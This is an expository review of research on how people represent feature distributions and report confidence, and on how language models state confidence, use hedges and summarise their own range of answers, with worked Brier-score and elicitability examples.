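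For colour distributions, the equivalent would be to guess from single search times whether the preceding distractors had been uniform or Gaussian. One search time probably provides very little information about that. Accuracy of exactly 50% on the explicit test would still be worse than any above-chance accuracy from search times, but the gap could be much smaller than a clear search-time curve and a failed explicit test suggest.

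### Asking about one colour at a time

If the difficulty lies in comparing whole sets, observers might report more detail when asked about one colour at a time. In *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, Khvostov, Ásgeirsson and Kristjánsson (2025) showed ten people 36 coloured disks for 800 milliseconds. Participants then saw one colour and used a slider to report how many disks, from 0 to 8, had been that colour. On each trial, the disks' colours followed a Gaussian, uniform or two-peaked distribution around a new mean. Kristjánsson also co-wrote the 2021 study.

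The average reports followed all three shapes. After uniform displays, they stayed flat up to about 9.7 steps from the mean and then fell. After Gaussian displays, they were highest at the mean and fell steadily. After two-peaked displays, they rose by 0.21 disks per step from the mean towards the peaks and fell beyond them. Every participant's reports showed both the rise and the fall. A summary with only a mean and a spread would put the highest count at the mean in all three cases.

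However, participants could have estimated the count from just the mean and variance of the colours. The three distributions had the same range but standard deviations of about 5.3, 7.7 and 9.5 steps. Before the main experiment, participants did 80 training trials and saw the correct answer after each one, so they could have learned that very varied displays contain few disks of the average colour. Using this strategy would still require explicit knowledge about the display, but not direct access to the shape of its colour distribution.

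A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. In a conference abstract, *Explicit Access to Detailed Feature Distribution Representations*, Khvostov, Golomb and colleagues (2025) report that 17 people's answers also followed the skew of a distribution, which can't be worked out from its mean and variance. In *Can the Visual System Explicitly Represent Distributions of Emotional Expressions?*, Koch and Khvostov (2026) also found that people's reports closely followed colour distributions, but their reports of the emotions in a group of faces were much noisier.

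Khvostov and colleagues also considered whether people look at only a few disks and extrapolate. They fitted a model that adds noise to each colour, counts matching disks in a sample and scales the count up to the whole display. The best-fitting sample sizes ranged from 19 to 36 disks, far more than the three or four objects people can usually hold in working memory. But the model scales up counts from small samples by a random whole number, which adds noise that a sensible guesser could avoid. The fits may therefore exaggerate how many disks people used.

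The slider results are hard to reconcile with the view that people can report only a mean and a variance. The participants did no search task, so the results don't show whether reports and search use the same representation. Khvostov and colleagues also note that people doing the slider task knew they would have to report frequencies and could do so after one display, whereas implicit learning happens during another task and takes more displays when the distribution has two peaks.

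### Using the same displays for both tasks

Daun Jung, Junghyun Park and Sang Chul Chong compared explicit and implicit tasks more directly in *Revisiting the dissociation of explicit and implicit ensemble representations*, a conference abstract from May 2026. They tested 96 people, more than five times as many as in 2021. Each person did both tasks with identical displays, in separate sessions one to three days apart.

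In the first run of five to seven displays, the distractors came from either a broad Gaussian or a uniform distribution. In the second run, they came from a narrower Gaussian whose mean differed from the first by up to 80° in either direction. In the implicit task, search times again depended on the distance between the distributions. In the explicit task, people judged whether the distribution had changed. They detected more changes as the distance grew, but the shape of the increase depended on the first distribution, and the curves for the uniform and Gaussian distributions crossed. The pattern closely resembled a theoretical measure of how much the two distributions overlap.

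Jung and colleagues also correlated explicit and implicit reaction times within each participant. The average correlation was weak but reliably different from zero, and they interpret it as a sign of partly shared noise. They conclude that the two tasks are different ways of accessing the same representation.

Their results weaken the case for independent representations, but they don't establish a shared one. If the uniform and Gaussian distributions differed in variance, as they did in many earlier search studies, an observer with only a mean and a variance could also produce crossing curves. A change from the wider distribution to a narrow one would be easier to notice when the mean stayed the same, because their widths would differ more. After a large shift in the mean, a change from the narrower distribution would be easier to notice, because it would overlap less with the one that followed.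 The correlation could also arise because both tasks depend on the distance between the distributions. If that distance affected two separate representations of the same displays, reaction times would vary together even if the noise were independent.

Implicit measures don't always reveal more than explicit ones. In *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception*, Khayat, Pavlovskaya and Hochstein (2023) showed 96 online participants sets of eight circles, lines or discs that varied in size, tilt or brightness. In the implicit task, participants said whether a test item had been in the set, or which of two items had been. They mostly couldn't remember individual items and favoured those near the average, even if the set hadn't contained them. In the explicit task, they compared test items directly with the average.

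The explicit judgments were more precise for all three features, whether the items appeared together, one after another in the same place, or one after another in different places. On a 30-unit scale, the curve for judgments about one test item was 7.0 units wide in the implicit task and 3.4 in the explicit one. With two test items, the widths were 8.4 and 1.9. The explicit task always came later, so practice might have helped, but seven new people who did only the explicit task performed almost identically.

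The difference arises partly because observers were answering different questions. Even someone who knew the average perfectly should report that an item far from it was in the set, if it was. A wide curve for membership judgments therefore doesn't measure only uncertainty about the average. Khayat and colleagues also hesitate to infer separate mechanisms, and suggest that people may use a single mechanism more efficiently when they deliberately attend to the average.

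People sometimes report the mean of a distribution more precisely than their indirect behaviour reveals it, but in other experiments their behaviour follows a distribution's shape even though they fail to identify that shape. The evidence from vision supports a difference between tasks more clearly than a fixed boundary between what people represent and what they can report.

### Confidence among three options

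Besides reporting colours and other features on a screen, observers can rate their confidence in their own decisions. These ratings could also reflect more or less of a distribution. According to the leading theory, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, confidence reflects the probability that the chosen option is correct. In *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, Li and Ma (2020) tested this theory with three options instead of the usual two.

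Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots, which the researchers described as groups of people seen from above, and a black dot that belonged to one of the groups. They decided which group it came from and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They could look at the display for as long as they liked. Li and Ma could vary the probabilities of all three options by moving the clouds and the black dot.

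They compared three rules for turning these probabilities into confidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities from highest to lowest:

- The Max rule uses p₁, as the Bayesian confidence hypothesis requires.
- The Difference rule uses p₁ − p₂, the lead of the best option over the next best.
- The Entropy rule uses −H, so that confidence falls as the probabilities spread out over the options.

All three rules rank decisions in the same order when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one case and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. The Max rule gives equal confidence in both. The Difference rule gives less confidence in the first, because the top option leads by 0.05 instead of 0.25. The Entropy rule gives more confidence in the first, because its entropy is 1.23 bits instead of 1.50.

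People's ratings fit the Difference rule best. In the first experiment, with 13 people, confidence was lowest around the two clouds closest together when the three were unevenly spaced, and only the Difference rule reproduced this. On the Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, it beat the Max rule by 391 points and the Entropy rule by 1,937. In the second experiment, with 11 people and clouds arranged in two dimensions, the margins were 541 and 1,631.

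Participants in these two experiments never learned whether their answers were right, which might have made it hard to estimate the probability of being correct. In a third experiment, also with 11 people, Li and Ma showed participants the correct group after every trial. The Difference rule still fit the data best, but its lead over the Max rule shrank to 100 points. Simulations suggested that the choice of trials could explain the smaller lead, because more of the black dots lay far to one side, where all the rules predict high confidence.

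Li and Ma offer two explanations, and the experiments can't distinguish between them. People may know that their probability estimates are noisy and rate how likely they are to have picked the best option. A close runner-up then lowers confidence because a small error could have reversed the order. Alternatively, people may break a decision among several options into simpler comparisons and largely set aside the least likely option.

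If the Difference rule holds more widely, a person's confidence contains some information about the runner-up that the probability of being right does not. In the earlier example of a 60% answer, the lead is 56 percentage points when ten alternatives have 4% each, but only 20 when a single alternative has 40%. People should therefore feel less sure in the second case, although the chance of being right is the same.

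The lead is still a summary, so different distributions can have the same lead. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 give a lead of 0.20, as do 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, but the best option is less likely to be right in the second case. Converting a rating based on the lead into a chance of being right therefore requires knowing how the rest of the probability is divided. Li and Ma also warn against equating such ratings with the confidence researchers infer from animals that wait for a reward or choose a safe option, because the animals never explicitly report their confidence.

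## What a single stated confidence can carry

In Li and Ma's experiments, people's confidence ratings depended on both the option they chose and the runner-up. A language model's stated confidence could in principle reflect both too. In practice, the question and the scoring rule limit what the number can convey, and models use only a small part of the scale.

### Asking for a number, a label or a phrase

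Researchers most often ask for a percentage. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models to answer a question and then give a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Researchers can also ask the model to choose from a set of ordered labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered five, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted each into a fixed probability. A third option is to let the model write ordinary prose and interpret hedges such as "probably" or "I think".

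If all these formats measured the same thing, their results should agree. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Besides the percentage and the labels, they offered a bet that earned one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and scored zero for a pass. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 between formats as the minimum for calling them consistent. The correlations were 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and bets, and −0.07 between percentages and bets.

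One reason is that the percentages hardly varied. Of 15,000 responses, 13,121 were 90% or higher, and a nearly constant number can't closely track another. But the models' bets also contradicted their percentages. Answering is the better bet on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

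Researchers can also ask for several numbers at once. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. With four options, this yields three independent numbers instead of one, but their main scores used only the probability of the option the model favoured.

### The Brier score and its three parts

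Expected calibration error and AUROC each measure one property of a confidence signal. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in the i-th answer and zᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

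In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts. Sort the n answers into groups with the same confidence. If group k has nₖ answers, confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, and the overall accuracy is a, then

Brier = Σ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term, reliability, is a squared version of the calibration error, so smaller is better. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. The formula subtracts it, so larger is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy. The split is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence and approximate if a group covers a range of confidences.

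Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. One confidence signal assigns 60% to every answer. Another assigns 95% to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 45% to the other 50, 15 of which are right.

| | Always 60% | Either 95% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1625 |

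The second signal has a worse calibration error than the constant signal but a better Brier score. Changing its 95% to 90% and its 45% to 30% would fix its calibration, but no such change can make the constant signal separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What a scoring rule can reward

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected squared error is

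p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result.

The formula depends on the answer distribution only through p. A model that is 60% sure gets the same expected score whether the other 40% is on one alternative answer or spread over ten. A distribution over K possible answers has K − 1 free numbers, and the stated confidence gives one of them, so it is a summary. People seem to lower their confidence when there is a close runner-up, but a model that did this would get a worse expected score.

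*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) calls a property of a distribution elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only reporting its true value gets the best expected score. For a numerical quantity, squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median. According to *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025), other quantiles and the whole distribution are also elicitable, but the variance, skewness and kurtosis are not on their own.

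If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. This is because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so a report that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture. Variance fails this test, so it is not elicitable. A quantity certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one certain to be 10, but if a coin toss decides between 0 and 10, the variance is 25. Entropy also fails, because certainty about Paris and certainty about Toulouse both have an entropy of 0 bits, while an even mixture of the two has 1 bit.

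The variance becomes elicitable when the forecaster reports two numbers, the mean and the average of the squared values. Each is elicitable, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses this argument to show that the mean and variance are jointly elicitable.

These limits assume that the score uses a single outcome. Frongillo and Kash note that a score based on several independent outcomes can elicit the variance from one report. For example, half the squared difference between two draws equals the variance on average, so it can serve as the target. A factual question usually has only one correct answer to compare with a forecast, but a researcher can sample a model's own answers repeatedly. The researcher can therefore reward the model for accurately reporting the spread of its answers, though not by marking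 each answer right or wrong.

Marking answers right or wrong also can't teach a model to report honestly how sure it is of a probability it states, such as "60%". Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails but has no idea which. Both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, so any report they might make has the same expected score for both. No rule for scoring that toss can therefore reward each of them for reporting their own belief. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach the same conclusion for scoring rules in general.

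Frongillo and Kash also point out that a single real number with unlimited digits could encode an entire distribution, so the theory has to restrict what kinds of report it allows. A whole-number percentage has only 101 possible values, so it could encode little of a distribution this way, and models use far fewer values than that.

### How much of the scale models use

Dai and Wang tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible confidence values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

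The entropy of the reports ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, about what a model would produce by using two to four values equally often. Using all 101 values equally often would give 6.66 bits. The entropy is an upper limit on how much information the reports can carry about anything else, such as the chance of being right or the other answers the model considered.

The few values the models used still carried information about correctness, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. Dai and Wang computed a ratio that equals 1 when confidence captures all the available information about whether answers are right. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a scale of 0–5 was too coarse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports still clustered near the top.

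Smaller models use even less of the confidence scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small reasoning models. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

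### Stated confidence, repeated answers and hidden states

The October 2026 study by Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with two implicit measures: agreement among ten sampled answers, and a linear probe of the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the model's answers would vary, not whether they would be right. They used six sets of questions, three on facts and three on mathematics, which gave 30 combinations of model and question set.

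Across all the test questions, the expected calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence (from the five labels), 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for the probe. The differences were within sampling error, but the three figures come from different sets of questions. In a follow-up analysis of the same generated answers, usable stated confidences covered 1,166 questions in 12 of the 30 combinations, the probe covered 2,400 in 24, and agreement covered 2,451 in 29.

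All three signals were available for 842 questions in ten combinations, and the models got 28% of these right. The signals were no longer equal on these questions.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

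Agreement had the worst calibration error, but it had the best Brier score because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. At 28% accuracy, the Brier score's uncertainty term is about 0.202. Stated confidence accounted for 16% of that term, the probe for 25% and agreement for 31%.

Stated confidence had a low calibration error, even though nearly all of these models' percentages were above 90, because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated it within each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated values never rose above 50% and stayed near the average accuracy, much like the constant signal in the worked example.

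Recalibration also gives any signal some resolution, because even a constant signal would then match the accuracy of each combination, and those accuracies differ. Agreement may therefore have more than twice the resolution of stated confidence on individual questions. But it takes about ten times as much compute, because it uses ten answers instead of one. Averaging ten stated confidences might narrow the gap in resolution. All five models are also small and from one family.

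Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar contrast in Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model used to identify dishes in photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% however Ferdous altered the images. With the coarsest images, 92% of its answers were right, so the calibration error was small. Yet stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), while average token probability separated them very well (0.95). These figures rest on only about eight errors. In very dark images, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence and token probability both stayed high, so token probability also failed to reflect the drop in accuracy.

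### From general overconfidence to a mixed picture

Studies from 2022 to 2024 mostly found that models were overconfident. Ferdous cites one in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%. But another study, from 2023, found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than estimates from their token probabilities. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true. How assertive its explanations sounded was only weakly related to its internal certainty.

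Results for newer models vary much more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been at a certain place and time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models scored worse than someone who guesses every answer and always states 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was more accurate when it was more confident, but it was underconfident on all four types of question.

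The level of confidence also differs between equally accurate models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models 102 questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right, but GPT's average confidence was 97.9% and Claude's was 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol but got only 84.3% right.

Much of this variation may come from the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does, so whether a model looks overconfident depends partly on the test. To vary only the difficulty, the team asked models to guess a person's age at death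 and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For guesses within one year, the average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability, from US life tables, was 9.6%. Reasoning models adjusted to difficulty much better than chat models, with a calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

A very hard test therefore produces extreme overconfidence even in a strong model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave them an average chance of 61.7% but settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by stating 10.3% for every problem. Selecting problems this way makes the model look worse, because it favours problems whose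 difficulty the model underestimated. Still, the model tended to give higher chances to the problems it settled.

On more routine work, stated confidence can be well calibrated. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three recent Claude models had median calibration errors between 0.066 and 0.075. A specialised model that returns a probability distribution over the labels had an error of 0.157, though it did better than the other 16 language models. Stated confidence can therefore be better calibrated than a distribution read directly from a model.

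Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable correlation with being right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models, so a stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

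### What hedging phrases add

Hedges fit more naturally into conversation than percentages do. They can be judged by faithful calibration, which is the agreement between how sure a sentence sounds and how consistently the model would repeat the claim, whether or not the claim is true. A model might fail this test only because it uses words differently from people. If it always used "perhaps" to mean 90% confidence, the word would still be informative.

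Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence with a hedge, they sampled more answers to the same question and computed the share that did not contradict the sentence. They defined a hedge's meaning for a model as the average of these shares over all the model's sentences with that hedge.

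These meanings were fairly stable within a task. The value of a hedge, estimated from one set of questions, differed from the consistency of new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across tasks, the difference rose to 0.12 to 0.29. The hedges also had similar values, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their mean.

For most models, the order of the hedges from weakest to strongest was similar across tasks, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In many models, then, the information comes mainly from whether a sentence has a hedge, and the choice of phrase adds little. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked models to hedge only when uncertain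 and to use at most one hedge per sentence.

People also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers of seven languages 80 hedged answers per language and asked for the lowest and highest probability each answer seemed to convey. In English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. The models' calibration was best in English, and it still varied by language after the team adjusted for differences in accuracy.

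Terranova and colleagues turned the ranges for each phrase into a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose position and width can both vary. A hedge then has two numbers attached to it where a percentage has one, but the width describes how much readers differ over the phrase, not how uncertain the model is. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also use Beta distributions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, and interpret a narrow curve as a sign that readers agree about the phrase. Their method for correcting hedges shifts the mean of the curve towards the observed accuracy but keeps its concentration, because there is no correct concentration to aim for. If some readers take "probably" to mean 55% and others 80%, the curve for "probably" is wide whether the model would repeat its answer every time or alternate between Paris and Toulouse.

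## Asking a model to describe its own range of answers

A sentence such as "It's most likely Paris, but it could be Toulouse" can name the alternatives that "probably" leaves out. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether language models can write such sentences about their own answers. Its scoring method, also called SelfReflect, scores a description by how closely it matches the answers the model would give if asked many times, whether or not those answers are true.

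### When a summary loses nothing

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question N times and writes a summary S of the answers A₁, …, A_N. The model then answers once more, and B is the new answer. Kirchhof and colleagues call the summary ideal if it provides as much information about B as the N answers do:

I(S; B) = I(A₁, …, A_N; B).

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that this condition is equivalent to

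p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, A_N),

so someone who had read only the summary would predict the next answer exactly as well as someone who had read all N answers. Statisticians call such a summary predictively sufficient.

If a model answers "Paris" 40 times out of 50 and "Toulouse" the other 10, a sentence that gives those two shares is sufficient because, as with the coin tosses, the order doesn't matter. A sentence that mentions only Paris, adds Orléans, or swaps the two shares is not sufficient. A verbal report can therefore be a summary and still keep everything that matters for predicting the model's answers.

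### The missing-word test

Nobody can compare probabilities for every possible sentence, so Kirchhof and colleagues compare predictions of single words. A second language model, the judge, makes these predictions. The test has four steps:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model as a reference, and 50 more as test answers.
2. Remove one word from a test answer, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
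3. Ask the judge for the missing word twice, once after it has read the summary and once after it has read the 50 reference answers.
4. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of word probabilities.

The researchers repeat this for every word except very common ones, and average over all test answers and questions. The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least probability that has to move, weighted by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. If all words count as equally far apart, it reduces to the total-variation distance,

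½ Σ |p(w | summary) − p(w | answers)|,

where the sum runs over all words w. In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the answers. The distance is about 0.10.

Single words are enough because any sentence can be turned into any other of the same length by replacing one word at a time. At each step, the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities equals the ratio of two missing-word probabilities. If the summary and the answers lead to the same missing-word probabilities everywhere, all these ratios agree, so the two distributions over sentences are proportional. Since both add up to 1, they are identical.

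The proof assumes that the summary depends only on the sampled answers, which isn't the case when a model describes its answers without seeing any samples. The score still measures how much the description misleads the judge, but the proof no longer links the score to sufficiency.

### What the score rewards

The paper works through an example with seven answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. The scores below are distances multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

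| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Röntgen most likely, the others possible | 84 |
| The same, with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |
| Becquerel most likely, the others possible | 92 |

Adding the missing names improves the score by 18 points. Putting the wrong person first worsens it by 8, and mentioning X-rays improves it by 6, so the score depends on factual detail as well as on uncertainty. Even the best summary scores 78, partly because it omits the Zeeman effect and partly because the judge's predictions are noisy.

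To check the method on a larger scale, Kirchhof and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of sampled answers to 3,000 questions, along with versions that were worse in known ways. SelfReflect ranked the good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and above an almost-good one, which left out some options or details, in 93.2%. A language model that rated the summaries directly ranked the good summary above the almost-good one in 47.3% of cases, no better than chance.

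The method is less reliable when summaries differ in whether they say how likely each option is. When one summary gave percentages and the other joined the options with "or", the method ranked the one with percentages higher 80.1% of the time. This fell to 72.8% when the summary used words such as "most likely" instead of percentages.

The researchers also asked people which of two summaries better described ten sampled answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.69 between SelfReflect and the majority of raters, and 0.72 among individual raters. The main experiment depends on comparing a plain answer with a summary the model wrote after reasoning. On those pairs, agreement fell to 0.33 between SelfReflect and the majority, and to 0.45 among raters.

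### Plain answers against self-descriptions

The main experiment tested 16 open models without built-in reasoning on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the harder SimpleQA. The baseline was the model's plain answer, produced by picking the most probable token at each step. The researchers compared it with the model's responses to two other prompts. One asked directly for a summary of the possible answers, and the other, a chain-of-thought prompt, told the model to reason about the possibilities before summarising them. The researchers also sampled 10 or 20 answers, gave them back to the same model and asked it to summarise them.

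The table shows six of the models. Its second column gives the share of questions on which a model's samples all agreed.

| Model | Samples agree | Plain answer | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | 20 samples, then summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
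| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to summarise its own range of answers rarely beat the plain answer, and never by more than 2 points overall. For most of the larger models, it made the score worse. Summarising 20 samples beat the plain answer for 15 of the 16 models.

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, none of which improved on the plain answer. Two of them, QwQ 32B and a version of DeepSeek R1, were 9 and 12 points worse. However, they were describing answers sampled from a related model, Qwen2.5 32B, because the researchers could not switch off the two models' reasoning. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B described their own answers and were only 3 points and 1 point worse. But they gave those answers without reasoning and wrote their summaries with it. Reasoning can change a model's answer, so a summary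 might have fitted the answers the model would have given after reasoning.

### Why the plain answer is hard to beat

When all of a model's samples agree, the plain answer is an ideal summary, and adding any alternative makes it worse. Averaging over all questions therefore favours models that don't hedge.

On SimpleQA, chain of thought beat the plain answer by 1 to 5 points for all five models whose samples agreed on no more than 5% of the questions. It did worse than the plain answer for all 11 other models, whose samples agreed on at least 15%.

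Unneeded hedging can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5 72B, though. Chain of thought lowered its score by 4 points on TriviaQA, where its samples agreed on 85% of questions. If unneeded hedging were the only problem, the drop should have been much smaller on SimpleQA, where its samples agreed on only 18%, but it was 5 points. The model's summaries were probably also worse than its plain answers on many questions where its samples varied.

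The differences are more significant than they look beside scores of around 90, because the usable range is narrow. People who wrote their own summaries of this model's sampled answers scored 90 on a subset of questions, and the model's summaries of its samples scored 88 on the same subset. The 7-point gain from 20 samples is also an average that includes the half of questions on which the samples agreed. If the whole gain came from the other half, it would average about 14 points on those questions, nearly as large as the gain from adding the missing names in the Nobel example.

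### The options that models list

Kirchhof and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5 72B's chain-of-thought summaries for 500 questions from each set. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each summary and each group of samples by whether it contained one answer or several.

| | One option in the summary | Several options in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in the samples | 18% | 36% |
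| Several answers in the samples | 7% | 39% |

The samples contained several answers for 46% of the questions, and a plain answer omits the alternatives in all of those cases. But the summaries listed several options even for two thirds of the questions on which the samples agreed, compared with 85% of those on which the samples varied. Whether a summary listed several options was therefore only a weak clue to whether the model's answers varied.

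The summaries gave several options more often on harder sets of questions, but the increase was too small to match the change in the samples. From TriviaQA to SimpleQA, the share of questions with varied samples rose from 16% to 78%, while the share of summaries with several options rose only from 62% to 89%. The classification also counted a group of samples as agreeing when one or two of them differed, so some of the apparently unneeded alternatives may have been answers the model did occasionally give.

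Even when a summary rightly listed several options, they could differ from the answers the model gave when sampled. When asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model suggested two dates in 1679. The ten sampled answers shown in the paper range from 1616 to 1886, and none is in 1679.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the mismatch. Kirchhof and colleagues report that they tried hard to optimise their prompts, but they asked the model to summarise "all possible answers to this question", not the answers it would give if asked repeatedly. A model could follow that instruction by listing answers that seem plausible in general. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a more direct test, which presents an ethical dilemma and asks the model to predict the probabilities it will state after reasoning step by step. A request like this would better test whether a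 model can describe its own behaviour.

An unfaithful list can still help a user. As graded by a language model, 71.3% of the plain answers, 74.1% of the chain-of-thought summaries and 76.0% of the summaries of samples included the correct answer. Some of the extra options may reflect knowledge that samples miss, since *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that models' token probabilities were too concentrated, while their stated distributions captured the shape of a group's opinions.

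### Sampling first, then summarising

The success of the sampling method shows that models can express a distribution in a sentence when given sampled answers. For about half of the TriviaQA questions that Kirchhof and colleagues examined, the summary of Qwen2.5 72B's samples looked like an ordinary answer. It listed two or three options for most of the rest, and for about 5% it gave a long list, such as 11 candidates for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade.

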